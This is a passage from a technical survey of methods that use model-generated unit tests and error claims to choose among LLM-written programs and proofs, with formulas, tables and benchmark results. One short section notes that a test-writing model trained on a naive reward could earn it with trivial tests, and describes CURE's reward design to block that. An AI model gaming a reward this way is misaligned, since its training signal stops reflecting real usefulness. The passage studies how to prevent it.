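Even if correct tests caught every fault, more than half of the tests would have to be correct. Shi and colleagues estimate s by branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that the tests execute. At a coverage of 0.96, more than 51% of the tests would have to be correct. Coverage probably overstates s, because a test can execute a faulty branch without triggering the fault. With s = 0.6, as in the CodeGen example, the threshold rises to 62.5%.

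Their own results suggest that this assumption is far too pessimistic. They compared their model with others, including CodeRM. Only 32.8% of CodeRM's test suites for HumanEval+ (a version of HumanEval with stricter tests) ran without an error or a failed assertion. According to the condition, passing such tests should be evidence against a program. Yet choosing programs by these tests raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 53.4% to 72.1%, almost exactly the same as with their own model's test suites, 85.9% of which passed. On MBPP+, 44.7% of CodeRM's test suites passed, and accuracy rose from 49.2% to 66.6%. Incorrect programs must have failed many of the incorrect tests, as expected if there are many ways to be wrong.

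The condition may still be useful as a safe requirement for someone who knows nothing about e₀. Shi and colleagues also extend it to a choice among 100 programs, aiming to raise accuracy from 82.6% to 87.1%. Their formula gives a requirement of 71 test suites if 70% of the suites are correct and 21 if 85% are. It makes the same pessimistic assumption about incorrect tests.

### When correct outputs disagree with each other

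The derivation of t* assumed that correct outputs pass every correct check and fail every incorrect check. Neither always holds in practice. A correct program may time out on a correct test. If a task has several right answers, a correct program may also pass an incorrect test that accepts only one of them, because it happens to give that answer.

Let a₁ be the probability that a correct output passes a correct check and a₀ the probability that it passes an incorrect one. Correct outputs then pass more checks on average when

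t × (a₁ − e₁) > (1 − t) × (e₀ − a₀)

If a₁ is greater than e₁ and e₀ is greater than a₀, this gives the threshold

t* = (e₀ − a₀) / (a₁ − e₁ + e₀ − a₀)

Setting a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0 gives the original formula. In the CodeGen example, if correct programs failed 10% of the correct tests, the threshold would rise from 0.143 to 0.167. If they instead passed 5% of the incorrect tests, it would fall to 0.077. When correct outputs pass incorrect checks at least as often as incorrect outputs do, there is no threshold, and any correct checks in the pool give correct outputs an advantage.

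Silva and Perera (2026) built a version of this into *BACE*, a system that generates programs and tests and revises both over several rounds. The system tracks the probability that each program and each test is correct. When a program passes a test, the program's probability goes up if the test's probability is above a threshold and down if it is below. They set a₁ to 1, a₀ to 0.1, e₁ to 0.2 and e₀ to 0.25, which puts the threshold at 0.158. New tests start with a probability of 0.2, so passing one multiplies a program's odds of being correct by 1.17.

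This margin is narrow and depends on the assumed value of a₀. If a₀ were zero, the threshold would be 0.238, and a pass on a new test would multiply the odds by 0.83, so passing would count against the program. Silva and Perera chose the values by trying different settings and checking whether the system converged, so the values aren't measured error rates. Besides the generated tests, the system relies on the worked examples in each problem statement, which it treats as certainly correct.

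Silva and Perera compared it with AgentCoder, an earlier system that treats its generated tests as correct and revises programs to satisfy them. With the model GPT-OSS-120b, AgentCoder solved 52.1% of 80 recent LiveCodeBench problems, while the model alone solved 57.5% when asked directly for a program. They attribute the lower score to faulty tests that led AgentCoder to break working programs. The gap is about as large as the variation between AgentCoder's three runs, so the evidence that the tests did harm is weak, but they clearly didn't help.

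### Test accuracy and the gain from selection

If the theory is right, counting passes should help more as the share of correct tests rises. Hu and colleagues report the relevant figures for many models, averaged over four programming benchmarks. Each model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests per problem, and the program that passed the most tests was selected. The table shows two Qwen models before and after training with CURE, the method of Wang and colleagues. The last column uses each model's tests to select among programs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so only the tests differ.

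| Model | Correct tests | Correct programs | Best of 16 | Gain (points) | Gain on the 7B model's programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.6% | 19.0% | 22.1% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 32.4% | 23.9% | 33.2% | 9.3 | 10.1 |
| CURE-7B | 54.9% | 22.5% | 32.9% | 10.4 | 12.0 |
| CURE-14B | 82.4% | 30.1% | 41.8% | 11.7 | 14.6 |

The gain rises with the share of correct tests, and most of the increase comes while that share is still low. The old CodeGen error rates would predict a similar pattern. At those rates, ranking a pair correctly 95% of the time takes roughly 40 tests when 32% are correct, 10 when 55% are, and three or four when 82% are, so 16 tests are too few in the first case and more than enough in the other two. Selection also can't help on problems where none of the 16 programs is correct, which limits the gain however good the tests are.

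This is not a direct test of t*, because the rows are different models whose tests differ in e₁ and e₀ as well as in t, and the table doesn't give those error rates. Other models fit the pattern only loosely. AZR-7B-Coder gained 11.7 points, as much as CURE-14B, though only 27.0% of its tests were correct. Only 10.2% of its programs were correct, and perhaps many of the wrong ones were so badly broken that almost any test would reject them.

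A comparison within one model is more informative. Hu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to think through possible solutions and how they might fail before writing tests. On a smaller set of problems, this raised the share of correct tests from 12.5% to 37.2%, and the accuracy of the programs the tests selected rose from 26.5% to 33.7%. The new tests also targeted likely mistakes, so e₁ probably fell at the same time.

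Selection lowers none of the averages in their table, even where the tests were very poor. On CodeForces, a set of hard competition problems, only 5.3% of the tests from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder-Instruct were correct, but counting passes still raised accuracy from 5.4% to 7.9%. With e₁ at 0.4, the margin would be above zero only if e₀ were below 3.4%. That may be the case, or the correct tests may have been concentrated on a few problems. If half of the tests were correct on one problem in ten and none were correct on the rest, the average would be 5%. Counting passes would work well on the problems with correct tests and could do little harm on the others if nearly all of their programs were wrong anyway.

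Hu and colleagues found that programs that passed more tests were more often correct, and so were tests that more programs passed. Differences between problems could partly explain these patterns too, since an easy problem has more correct programs, more correct tests and more passes.

Averages can also mislead in the other direction. Chen and colleagues compared counting passes with picking a program at random, on problems where some programs were correct and others weren't. Counting passes did better in 11 of 13 combinations of model and benchmark. One of the two exceptions was CodeGen on HumanEval, where counting passes chose a correct program 28.6% of the time and random choice 32.5%. The example's error rates came from this same combination, and on those averages its tests are twice as good as they need to be. The share of correct tests presumably fell below the threshold on some problems.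 The pools also contained 100 programs each, which gave incorrect programs many chances to get the highest count.

### Public tests against generated tests

Many programming problem statements include a few public tests written by people. Nearly all of these tests are correct, so t is close to 1 and only e₁ limits them. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, July 2026) compared them with generated tests on LiveCodeBench. A Qwen model wrote five programs for each problem, and the experiment was run three times, giving 2,888 problem runs. The first program was correct in 72.3% of these problem runs, and at least one of the five was correct in 84.1%.

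| Selection method | Correct | Gain (points) | 95% confidence interval | Wrong choices fixed | Right choices spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 72.3% | | | | |
| Generated tests | 75.0% | +2.70 | 2.02 to 3.43 | 80 | 2 |
| Model from the same family chooses | 75.8% | +3.50 | 2.26 to 4.73 | 199 | 98 |
| Public tests | 80.5% | +8.14 | 6.99 to 9.36 | 235 | 0 |

The public tests gained three times as much as the generated tests. The public-test figure may be somewhat too high, because public tests can overlap with the official tests that decide whether a program is correct, and Hu had checked only 50 problems for overlap. The difference between generated tests and a model that reads the programs and chooses one is small enough to be chance, but the two methods behave very differently. The model fixed more than twice as many wrong choices, but it also replaced 98 right ones with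 wrong ones.

The generated tests did so little damage partly because they often had no effect on which program was chosen. When there were no tests, or no program passed them, the method fell back on the first program. Tests existed for 77% of the runs, but at least one program passed them in only 36%. Even if every run without tests had a correct program, at least 61% of the runs would have had both tests and a correct program. In roughly a quarter of all runs or more, every correct program must therefore have failed the tests, which can happen when a program has to pass all of them and some are wrong.

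The generated tests judged only 53% of the programs correctly, compared with 93% for the public tests. Calling every program correct would have been right about 72% of the time, so the generated tests failed Meehl and Rosen's standard that a test must beat the base rate. They still improved selection because their verdicts correlated positively with the truth (0.25, against 0.83 for the public tests), and choosing among programs for the same problem requires only that correct programs pass more often than incorrect ones.

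Developers can also use both kinds of test together. On 37 hard LiveCodeBench problems, Silva and Perera had GPT-OSS-120b write a pool of programs and kept only those that passed the public examples. Picking one of the remaining programs solved 29.7% of the problems. Picking the one that passed the most generated tests solved 33.3%, but the standard deviation was 5.6 points over three runs, so the gain could easily be noise.

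## Judging checks by the outputs that pass them

A developer can also read the pass matrix in the other direction and use the programs to work out which tests are right. This is usually easier. In the CodeGen example, 30 of 100 tests are correct, and an incorrect program passes 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the incorrect ones. Suppose there are also 100 programs, of which 20 are correct. The tests' pass counts are then:

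| | Passes from 20 correct programs | Passes from 80 incorrect programs, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct test | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Incorrect test | 0 | 8 | 8 |

More than six times as many programs passed a correct test as passed an incorrect one. The difference between programs was smaller, with a correct program passing 30 tests and an incorrect one 19.

In general, a random output passes a correct check with probability p + (1 − p) × e₁ and an incorrect check with probability (1 − p) × e₀. Correct checks therefore have higher pass counts on average when

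p > p* = (e₀ − e₁) / (1 − e₁ + e₀)

Hu and colleagues derive this alongside t*, the minimum share of correct checks for judging outputs, which is e₀ / (1 − e₁ + e₀). The denominators are the same, so t* is higher than p* by exactly

e₁ / (1 − e₁ + e₀)

In the example, t* is 0.14 and p* is −0.43. A negative p* means that correct tests get more passes than incorrect ones at any base rate. Even if all 100 programs were wrong, about 40 would pass a correct test and 10 an incorrect one. p* is negative whenever e₁ is larger than e₀. If the two are equal, p* is zero, and a single correct program in the pool is enough to give correct tests more passes on average.

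Judging tests by the programs that pass them also takes fewer verdicts than judging programs by the tests they pass. With 16 programs drawn at a base rate of 0.2, a correct test gets more passes than an incorrect one over 99% of the time, whereas with 16 tests, a correct program passes more tests than an incorrect one only 74% of the time.

### Why incorrect outputs help with one task and hurt the other

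The gap between the thresholds depends on e₁, the rate at which incorrect outputs pass correct checks. When an incorrect program passes a correct test, the pass counts as evidence for both, which helps in judging the test but hurts in judging the program.

Counting right answers instead of correct programs also shows this. A unit test contains a single expected answer, which is either right or wrong. A program that mishandles only empty lists is incorrect, but it gives the right answer on every other input, so its results are good evidence about most tests.

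Counted this way, both conditions require the share of right answers to exceed c/(1 + c), where c, as before, is the probability that two wrong answers to the same input agree. For tests, the share of right answers is t. For programs, it is the probability that a random program is right on a random input, which is p + (1 − p) × e₁. In the example, both shares exceed the threshold of 1/7. The tests give the right answer 30% of the time. The programs do so 52% of the time, although only 20% of them are fully correct, because partly correct programs also give some right answers.

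The advantage shrinks when incorrect programs tend to make the same mistakes as incorrect tests:

| Situation | e₁ | e₀ | p* | t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen values | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.43 | 0.14 |
| Shared misconception | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Yes/no task, incorrect programs right on 40% of inputs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Yes/no task, incorrect programs right on 70% of inputs | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.67 | 0.50 |

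With the shared misconception, a pool with 20% correct programs and 30% correct tests falls between the thresholds. Correct tests still get more passes than incorrect ones (52 against 40 from 100 programs), but incorrect programs pass more tests than correct programs do. A developer with such a pool could use the programs to remove incorrect tests but shouldn't yet use the tests to choose a program. If only 5% of the programs were correct, incorrect tests would also get more passes than correct ones.

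On yes/no tasks, where two wrong answers always agree, pass counts favour correct tests only if more than half of the programs answer a typical input correctly. This condition always holds if the incorrect programs are right more than half the time, which is why p* is negative in the last row.

Hu and colleagues argue that a usable model will rarely have e₀ above e₁. This assumption about how models fail seems plausible for most programming tasks, but a misleading problem statement could make it false.

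A lower threshold also doesn't guarantee that tests are easier to judge in a given pool, since the share of programs that are correct, p, may be much smaller than the share of tests that are correct, t. The average difference in pass rates is larger for tests than for programs unless t exceeds p by more than the gap between the thresholds, which is 0.57 for the CodeGen values. CURE-14B is close to that limit, since 82% of its tests and 30% of its programs are correct, a difference of 0.52.

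### Correct tests that are no use

So far all correct tests have had the same e₁, but in practice some are much more demanding than others. The next table again uses 100 programs and shows how many pass each of four kinds of test.

| Test | Passes if 20 programs are correct | Passes if 5 are correct | Pass rate of correct programs minus that of incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, every program passes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
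| Correct, 40% of incorrect programs pass | 52 | 43 | 0.6 |
| Correct, no incorrect program passes | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Incorrect, 10% of incorrect programs pass | 8 | 9.5 | −0.1 |

The test that the most programs pass can't help choose between them. The best test, which separates the programs perfectly, gets the fewest passes of the three correct tests, and when only 5% of the programs are correct, it gets fewer than the incorrect test. For a test that separates perfectly, e₁ is zero, so the thresholds p* and t* both equal e₀/(1 + e₀), or 0.09. Checks are easier to judge than outputs only to the extent that incorrect outputs pass them, and those passes also make a check less useful.

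The last column is the test's *discriminative power* (δ), the pass rate of correct outputs minus that of incorrect outputs. Sun and colleagues argue that only δ matters for ranking programs. A test is *informative* if δ is positive, *uninformative* if it is zero and *misleading* if it is negative. The margin J of a check drawn at random from the pool is the average δ.

Once tests that all programs pass or all programs fail are excluded, every correct test is informative in this scheme. Incorrect tests are either misleading or "constructive", and a constructive test has a positive δ despite its mistake. This can happen only when correct programs differ in behaviour. Suppose a task asks for any pair of numbers that adds up to a target, and a test accepts only one of several valid pairs. If 60% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones return that pair, δ is 0.5. A correct test that all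 correct programs and 90% of incorrect ones pass has a δ of only 0.1, so removing every incorrect test would discard the more useful of the two.

Measurements also show that correctness and usefulness don't always go together. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of generating tests for 877 contest problems. They counted a test as valid if all the correct programs they had sampled for the problem passed it, then measured how many of 9,347 wrong programs failed at least one valid test. They had selected wrong programs that failed in different ways, so that catching one common bug many times wouldn't inflate the score.

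When Qwen2.5-32B wrote inputs and expected outputs directly, its tests were valid 26.7% of the time and caught 15.4% of the wrong programs. When it instead wrote code to generate inputs and a slow, simple solution to compute the outputs, its tests were valid only 20.5% of the time but caught 22.0%. Both differences were larger between two methods that took expected outputs from a correct program. One method's tests were valid 65.5% of the time and caught 30.7% of the wrong programs, while the other's were valid 57.6% of the time and caught 51.6%. Luo and colleagues note that a generator can raise its share of valid tests just by producing many easy ones.

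### Measuring usefulness without knowing which programs are correct

Calculating δ directly requires knowing which programs are correct. Sun and colleagues found a way to estimate its relative size from the pass matrix alone. They set one test aside and rank the programs by their results on the remaining tests. Then they calculate how often a program that passed the set-aside test ranks above one that failed it, counting ties as half. This is the area under the ROC curve, with the set-aside test's results in place of the true labels. If the test is unrelated to the ranking, the area is one half.

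They prove that, in expectation,

leave-one-out AUC − 1/2 = [p(1 − p) / (u(1 − u))] × (A − 1/2) × δ

Here u is the share of programs that pass the set-aside test, and A is the probability that the remaining tests rank a correct program above an incorrect one.

The identity combines two steps. First, programs that pass the test are correct more often than those that fail it, by p(1 − p) × δ / (u(1 − u)). For a correct test in the CodeGen example, 20 of the 52 passing programs are correct and none of the 48 failing ones are, a difference of 0.38. Second, the remaining tests reveal this difference only as well as they distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, which contributes the factor A − 1/2. The second step assumes conditional independence.

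With 16 remaining tests, A is about 0.81 in the example. The expected leave-one-out AUC is then 0.62 for a correct test and 0.43 for an incorrect one, on opposite sides of one half. Their differences from one half, 0.12 and −0.07, aren't proportional to δ, because dividing by u(1 − u) exaggerates the difference for tests that nearly all or nearly no programs pass. Multiplying by u(1 − u) undoes this and gives 0.030 and −0.005, which have the same ratio as the values of δ, six to minus one.

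Apart from δ, the expression is p(1 − p) × (A − 1/2), which is nearly the same for every test in the pool. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the programs are correct. At a base rate of 1% or 99%, it is only 4% of its maximum, and chance variation can easily hide the signal. When every program is wrong, the leave-one-out method gives no information about which tests are useful, because no program is better than any other. Under the same assumptions, pass counts still identify correct tests in that case.

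The other factor, A − 1/2, depends on the remaining tests, so the circular problem of judging tests by code and code by tests remains. If those tests tend to rank incorrect programs above correct ones, the factor is negative, and informative tests look misleading and vice versa. The method therefore works only if the tests are good enough on average.

Giving more weight to tests that agree with the others improved selection. GPT-3.5-Turbo generated about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem. Choosing the program that passed the most tests gave a correct program for 80.5% of HumanEval problems, and the better of Sun and colleagues' two weighting methods raised this to 84.2%. HumanEval+ has a stricter standard for a correct program, so the same tests are more often misleading. There, weighting raised the rate from 69.5% to 74.4%.

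### Rewarding tests for being useful

The same distinction matters to anyone training a model to write tests. If a test earns a reward whenever all correct programs pass it, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write trivial tests. Wang and colleagues designed the reward in CURE to prevent this. During training, they use trusted tests to label each program as correct or incorrect, then score each generated test as follows:

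- If every correct program passes the test, its reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, its reward is minus the number of incorrect programs that pass it.

Suppose 4 of 16 programs are correct. A test that all 4 pass and 9 of the 12 incorrect programs fail earns 9 points. A test that all 16 pass earns nothing. An incorrect test loses two points if two incorrect programs pass it. It loses none if every program fails it, which makes sense because such a test doesn't change the ranking. The average reward over many tests, divided by the number of incorrect programs, equals the margin J for judging outputs.

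A constructive test can't get a positive reward under this scheme, because the second rule applies if even one correct program fails the test. The reward in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* is less strict. It measures the mutual information between a test's verdicts and the quality of the programs, and it is zero if better programs tend to fail the test. Trivial tests also get no reward, since giving every program the same verdict provides no information about quality.

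This reward also measures quality as the share of trusted tests that a program passes, instead of labelling programs correct or incorrect. Early in training almost no program is fully correct, so the labels would be nearly constant and test results would carry little information about them. The p(1 − p) term in the leave-one-out identity vanishes for the same reason. With the finer measure, a test can receive a reward for separating programs that pass six of seven trusted tests from those that pass two.

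### Improving programs and tests together

Hu and colleagues' method, CoSPlay, needs no trusted tests or training. It starts with 16 programs and 16 tests and uses each set to improve the other, based on which programs pass which tests.

The model first lists ideas for solving the problem and ways each might fail. Half of the test inputs target those failures, and the other half are ordinary valid inputs. For each input, the model works out the expected output four times, and CoSPlay keeps the test only if at least three answers agree. Hu and colleagues apply this filter to the tests rather than the programs because t* is the stricter threshold.

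Each of up to five rounds then has four steps:

1. Replace programs that pass no tests.
2. Rewrite the test with the fewest passes above zero, since a few programs may share its mistake.
3. Take the test with the most passes short of all 16, and ask the model to repair every program that fails it.
4. Replace tests that every program passes or every program fails.

The third step treats a high pass count as evidence that a test is correct, but excludes tests that every program passes because they don't show what to repair. The second step is riskier because the test with the fewest passes may be the most demanding correct one. Hu and colleagues say only that it is the most likely to share a mistake with some program.

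At the end, several programs often tie for the highest pass count. CoSPlay runs the tied programs on new inputs and chooses one from the largest group that gives the same outputs, on the theory that correct programs agree while incorrect ones differ.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over four benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%. The share of correct programs rose much less, from 19.0% to 23.3%, and the accuracy of the selected program rose from 22.1% to 33.2%. On a smaller set of problems, CoSPlay generated about 682,000 tokens per problem, 28 times as many as a method that samples 16 programs and 16 tests and counts passes.

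CoSPlay's tests were correct more often than CURE-7B's (78.3% versus 54.9%), but they were barely better at picking out correct programs. When choosing among the original Qwen model's programs, CURE-7B's tests picked a correct one 31.0% of the time, compared with 31.9% for CoSPlay's. Without CoSPlay's final grouping step, which CURE-7B didn't have, its rate was 31.3%.

Part of the reason may be that selection was near its limit, since even the best tests in the comparison reached only about 34% on these programs. CoSPlay's tests are probably also easier. Its agreement filter keeps inputs whose answers the model can reliably work out, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may discard useful tests whose outputs are hard to infer. The share of correct tests was highest (85.0%) on CodeForces, the hardest of the four benchmarks, where only 6.8% of the programs were correct. That would be surprising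 unless the filter left mainly easy inputs.

Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, on three samples of 200 problems:

| Version | Correct tests | Accuracy of selected program |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling of programs and tests | 12.5% | 26.5% |
| Full method, before the grouping step | 78.7% | 36.7% |
| No solution ideas or failure modes | 32.5% | 30.3% |
| No agreement filter | 63.7% | 33.3% |
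| No rounds of improvement | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| Rounds improve programs but not tests | 53.3% | 35.2% |
| Tests that no program passes stay in | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| Tests that every program passes stay in | 83.9% | 34.3% |

The last row is the clearest case of correct but useless tests. Leaving in the tests that every program passes raised test accuracy by about five points but lowered the selected program's accuracy by more than two. Leaving in the tests that no program passes did more damage, partly because most of them were wrong. The smaller differences in the last column amount to about ten problems out of 600, so they may not mean much.

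The benefit depends on how strong the model is for the task. In the middle of three regimes that Hu and colleagues distinguish, the model is good enough for pass counts to track correctness but still produces many bad programs and tests to replace. Seed-Coder-8B improved from 32.3% to 42.3% overall, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 39.3% to 50.0% on CodeForces.

A model can also be so strong for the benchmark that most of its programs and tests are already good, and replacing some of them mainly adds randomness. On LiveBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 77.3% to 76.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 68.0% to 66.0%.

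At the other extreme, the model is too weak, the share of correct tests starts below t*, and the rounds of improvement amplify errors. Hu and colleagues give the example of Absolute-Zero-7B on CodeForces, which fell from 11.3% to 10.0%, a difference of two problems in 150. It isn't obvious that poor tests caused the drop. In the same experiment, the share of correct tests rose from 15.7% to 84.9%, while the tests became slightly worse at selecting programs from the original Qwen model. Correct tests that were too easy would explain this at least as well as incorrect ones.

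### Checking proposed errors in proofs

A proof has no expected output to compare against, but a reviewer can claim that a particular step is wrong. Such a claim works like a generated check. It may be correct, describe an error that isn't there, or describe a real slip that doesn't affect the result. One can judge these claims first, then judge the proof using only the ones that hold up.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a language model that writes and verifies mathematical proofs. Its training includes "meta-verification", a check on the verifier's criticisms. This greatly reduced the number of nonexistent errors the verifier reported.

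Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of approach with voting in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. Their intended user is a mathematician who has time to read only a few machine-written proofs and wants to discard as many flawed proofs as possible while losing very few valid ones. In their method, a model reads the whole proof, then smaller parts of it, and lists possible errors. A model then judges each possible error 16 times as substantial, minor or not real. The proof's score is the highest number of "substantial" votes that any one error receives. In the voting alternative, a model judges 16 times whether the whole proof is valid, and the score is the number of rejections.

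They set the pass marks using 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and then tested both methods on other Putnam solutions. They chose a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems at the limit of what a model can judge.

| Target for valid proofs rejected | Method | Flawed proofs rejected | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Voting on the whole proof | 0 of 58 | 0 of 50 |
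| 5% | Validating proposed errors | 45 of 58 | 2 of 50 |
| 10% | Voting on the whole proof | 17 of 58 | 1 of 50 |
| 10% | Validating proposed errors | 47 of 58 | 3 of 50 |

If one proof in ten is valid, the second row means that the mathematician reads about three proofs for each valid one, compared with ten without filtering.

The contrast at the 5% target is somewhat exaggerated. At least two of the 100 valid solutions used for calibration had received 16 rejections out of 16, so voting could meet the target only by accepting everything. When Nie and colleagues chose the best pass mark on the test proofs themselves, voting rejected 38% of the flawed Putnam proofs and error validation rejected 70%, with at most 5% of valid proofs rejected. On a set of research-level proofs, the figures were 36% and 58%. Increasing the number of votes on each whole proof from 16 to 64 left the results about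 the same.

Judging a specific claim seems easier than judging a whole proof. On the research-level set, the area under the ROC curve was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for proposed errors. These numbers aren't fully comparable, because people labelled the proofs while a stronger language model labelled the errors.

However good the validation is, the method can still miss a flawed proof if no one proposes an error that the proof actually contains. Proposing more errors makes such a miss less likely but gives a valid proof more chances to be rejected. If the validator had a 1% chance of confirming each false claim of error, independently, a valid proof with ten such claims against it would have nearly a 10% chance of rejection.

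An output can contain a real error and still be right in its main conclusion. Using stronger models, Nie and colleagues applied the method to 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found mistakes in all of them, which experts confirmed. The main conclusions of all 11 remained valid after revision.

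## How pool size and selection rule change the condition

A positive margin means that a correct program usually passes more tests than an incorrect one. But when a developer picks the top scorer from 100 programs, a correct program has to outscore even the luckiest incorrect one. It can beat a random incorrect program over 99% of the time and still rarely come first.

The next table gives the probability that at least one incorrect program passes more tests than the correct programs do. It again uses the CodeGen values, with incorrect programs passing 40% of correct tests and 10% of incorrect ones, and assumes that exactly 30% of the tests are correct.

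| Incorrect programs | 30 tests | 100 tests | 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 8 | 24% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 80 | 94% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 800 | over 99.9% | 68% | under 0.1% |

With 30 tests, every correct program passes the same 9, and an incorrect one passes 5.7 on average. Each incorrect program has only a 3.5% chance of passing 10 or more, but with 80 of them, at least one very likely will. Adding correct programs doesn't help, because they all behave identically and none will pass more than 9.

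In two theorems from 2024, Chen and colleagues count a selection as accurate only if every incorrect program passes fewer tests than the correct ones. If q is the probability that a single incorrect program passes at least as many tests as the correct ones, accuracy with n⁻ incorrect programs is (1 − q)^(n⁻). Adding incorrect programs without changing the tests leaves q unchanged, so accuracy falls exponentially to 0. Adding correct tests makes q shrink exponentially, so accuracy approaches 1. Generating more tests also produces some incorrect ones, so this only works if the share of correct tests stays above the minimum t* derived earlier.

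### How many checks a larger pool needs

Sun and colleagues proved a guarantee that seems to conflict with the theorem about incorrect programs. If the developer ranks outputs by pass count and keeps the top k, the probability that at least one of them is correct is at least

1 − (n⁻/k) × exp(−m × δ̄²/2)

where m is the number of checks and δ̄ is their average discriminative power, which must be positive. This approaches 1 as m grows, for any number of incorrect outputs.

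The proof starts from a pairwise bound like the earlier ones. The probability that a given incorrect output ties or beats a correct one is at most exp(−m × δ̄²/2). The expected number of incorrect outputs that tie or beat the best correct one is therefore at most n⁻ times this bound. If the top k contains no correct output, at least k incorrect outputs must have tied or beaten the best correct one, and the probability of that is at most the expected number divided by k.

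The two results are compatible because they vary different things. Chen and colleagues hold the tests fixed while the incorrect programs multiply, and in that case the guarantee drops below zero and becomes empty. Sun and colleagues hold the pool of outputs fixed while the checks multiply. If both grow, the outcome depends on whether exp(m × δ̄²/2) grows faster than n⁻. To keep the probability of failure below ε, it is enough to have

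m ≥ (2/δ̄²) × ln(n⁻/(k × ε))

The number of checks therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of incorrect outputs. The table applies this to the CodeGen example, where δ̄ is 0.11, with a target of a 95% chance that the top output is correct. The last column is estimated with a normal approximation, counting ties as failures.

| Incorrect outputs | Checks required by the bound | Checks needed, roughly |
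|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 60 |
| 8 | 840 | 130 |
| 80 | 1,220 | 210 |
| 800 | 1,600 | 300 |

The bound is loose for the same reason the pairwise bounds are. In both columns, though, each tenfold increase in the number of incorrect outputs adds roughly the same number of checks. Keeping more than one output lowers the bound. With 80 incorrect outputs, it falls from 1,220 checks to about 950 if the developer keeps the top five and has some other way to choose among them.

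Sun and colleagues also varied the size of the pool in their GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment, keeping the share of correct programs constant and using all of the roughly 500 tests per problem. On MBPP, accuracy from pass counting fell from 70.8% with 20 programs to 68.6% with 200, while on the other benchmarks it stayed about the same. The drop is small, as expected with so many tests.

Adding tests helped less than the theory suggests, with accuracy levelling off after 50 to 100 tests, probably because tasks differ. Sun and colleagues compared every correct program with every incorrect one on each test, leaving out tests that all programs passed or all failed. On HumanEval, only the correct program passed in 23% of these comparisons, and only the incorrect one passed in 5%. On MBPP, the figures were 31% and 10%. Although the average margin was larger on MBPP, pass counting beat a random choice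 by only 1.8 percentage points there, compared with 12.1 on HumanEval. Of the 239 MBPP tasks that had both correct and incorrect programs, 52 had zero or negative average discriminative power, which adding similar tests would not fix.

### One strong incorrect output is enough

These calculations treat incorrect programs as interchangeable, but real pools contain near misses. Suppose one of the 80 incorrect programs passes 90% of the correct tests and, like the others, 10% of the incorrect ones. It then passes 34% of all tests, compared with 30% for a correct program. The average margin over the 80 programs only falls from 0.110 to 0.108, but the margin against the near miss is −0.04, so the more tests the developer runs, the more likely it is to outrank every correct program. For the top-ranked output to be reliably correct with many tests, the margin has to be positive against every incorrect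 output, not just on average.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, prove a bound that takes this into account. With N programs and K tests, the probability that pass counting selects an incorrect program is at most

(N − 1) × exp(−K × g²/2)

Here g is a cautious version of the margin. It is the probability that a random test is correct and catches the hardest-to-catch incorrect program, minus the share of tests that are incorrect. The bound holds only if g is positive. Subtracting the full share assumes that incorrect programs pass every incorrect test, the same worst case that Shi and colleagues used. In the CodeGen example, g is negative even without the near miss (0.18 − 0.70), although pass counting works there.

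The training method follows from the two parts of g. In the first stage, a model learns to write tests that agree with a known correct solution. The second stage targets near misses by giving the model one of its own incorrect programs and rewarding it only for a correct test that this program fails.

### Choosing by agreement

A developer can change the selection rule instead of generating more tests. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then picks a program from the highest-scoring group.

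Like CoSPlay's final grouping step and *UCoder* (2025), the rule assumes that incorrect programs are diverse and seldom agree by chance. If that is true, a large group of agreeing programs is evidence of correctness, even if many of the tests are wrong.

In the toy matrix from the opening section, pass counting chose multiplication, which passes four tests, over the two correct addition programs, which each pass three. CodeT gives the addition programs a score of 2 × 3 = 6 and multiplication a score of 1 × 4 = 4, so it correctly chooses addition.

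The opposite can also happen. Here is a pool of ten programs and six tests, of which four tests are correct:

| Programs | Correct tests passed | Incorrect tests passed | Pass count | CodeT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct program | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Two programs with the same bug | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Seven programs with different bugs | 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

Pass counting now chooses the correct program, and CodeT chooses one of the two with the shared bug.

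In a large pool, this comes down to a simple condition. Let p be the share of programs that are correct and b the share that have a particular bug in common. CodeT prefers the correct programs when

p × (number of correct tests) > b × (number of tests that the buggy programs pass)

The pool size cancels out of the condition. Generating more programs brings the observed shares closer to p and b, so the probability of a wrong choice between these two groups goes to 0 if the condition holds and to 1 if it fails. *B^4* proves this in another theorem. With 100 tests from the CodeGen example, the correct programs pass 30 and a typical buggy group passes about 19, so CodeT chooses correctly as long as the buggy group is less than about 1.6 times the size of the correct one.

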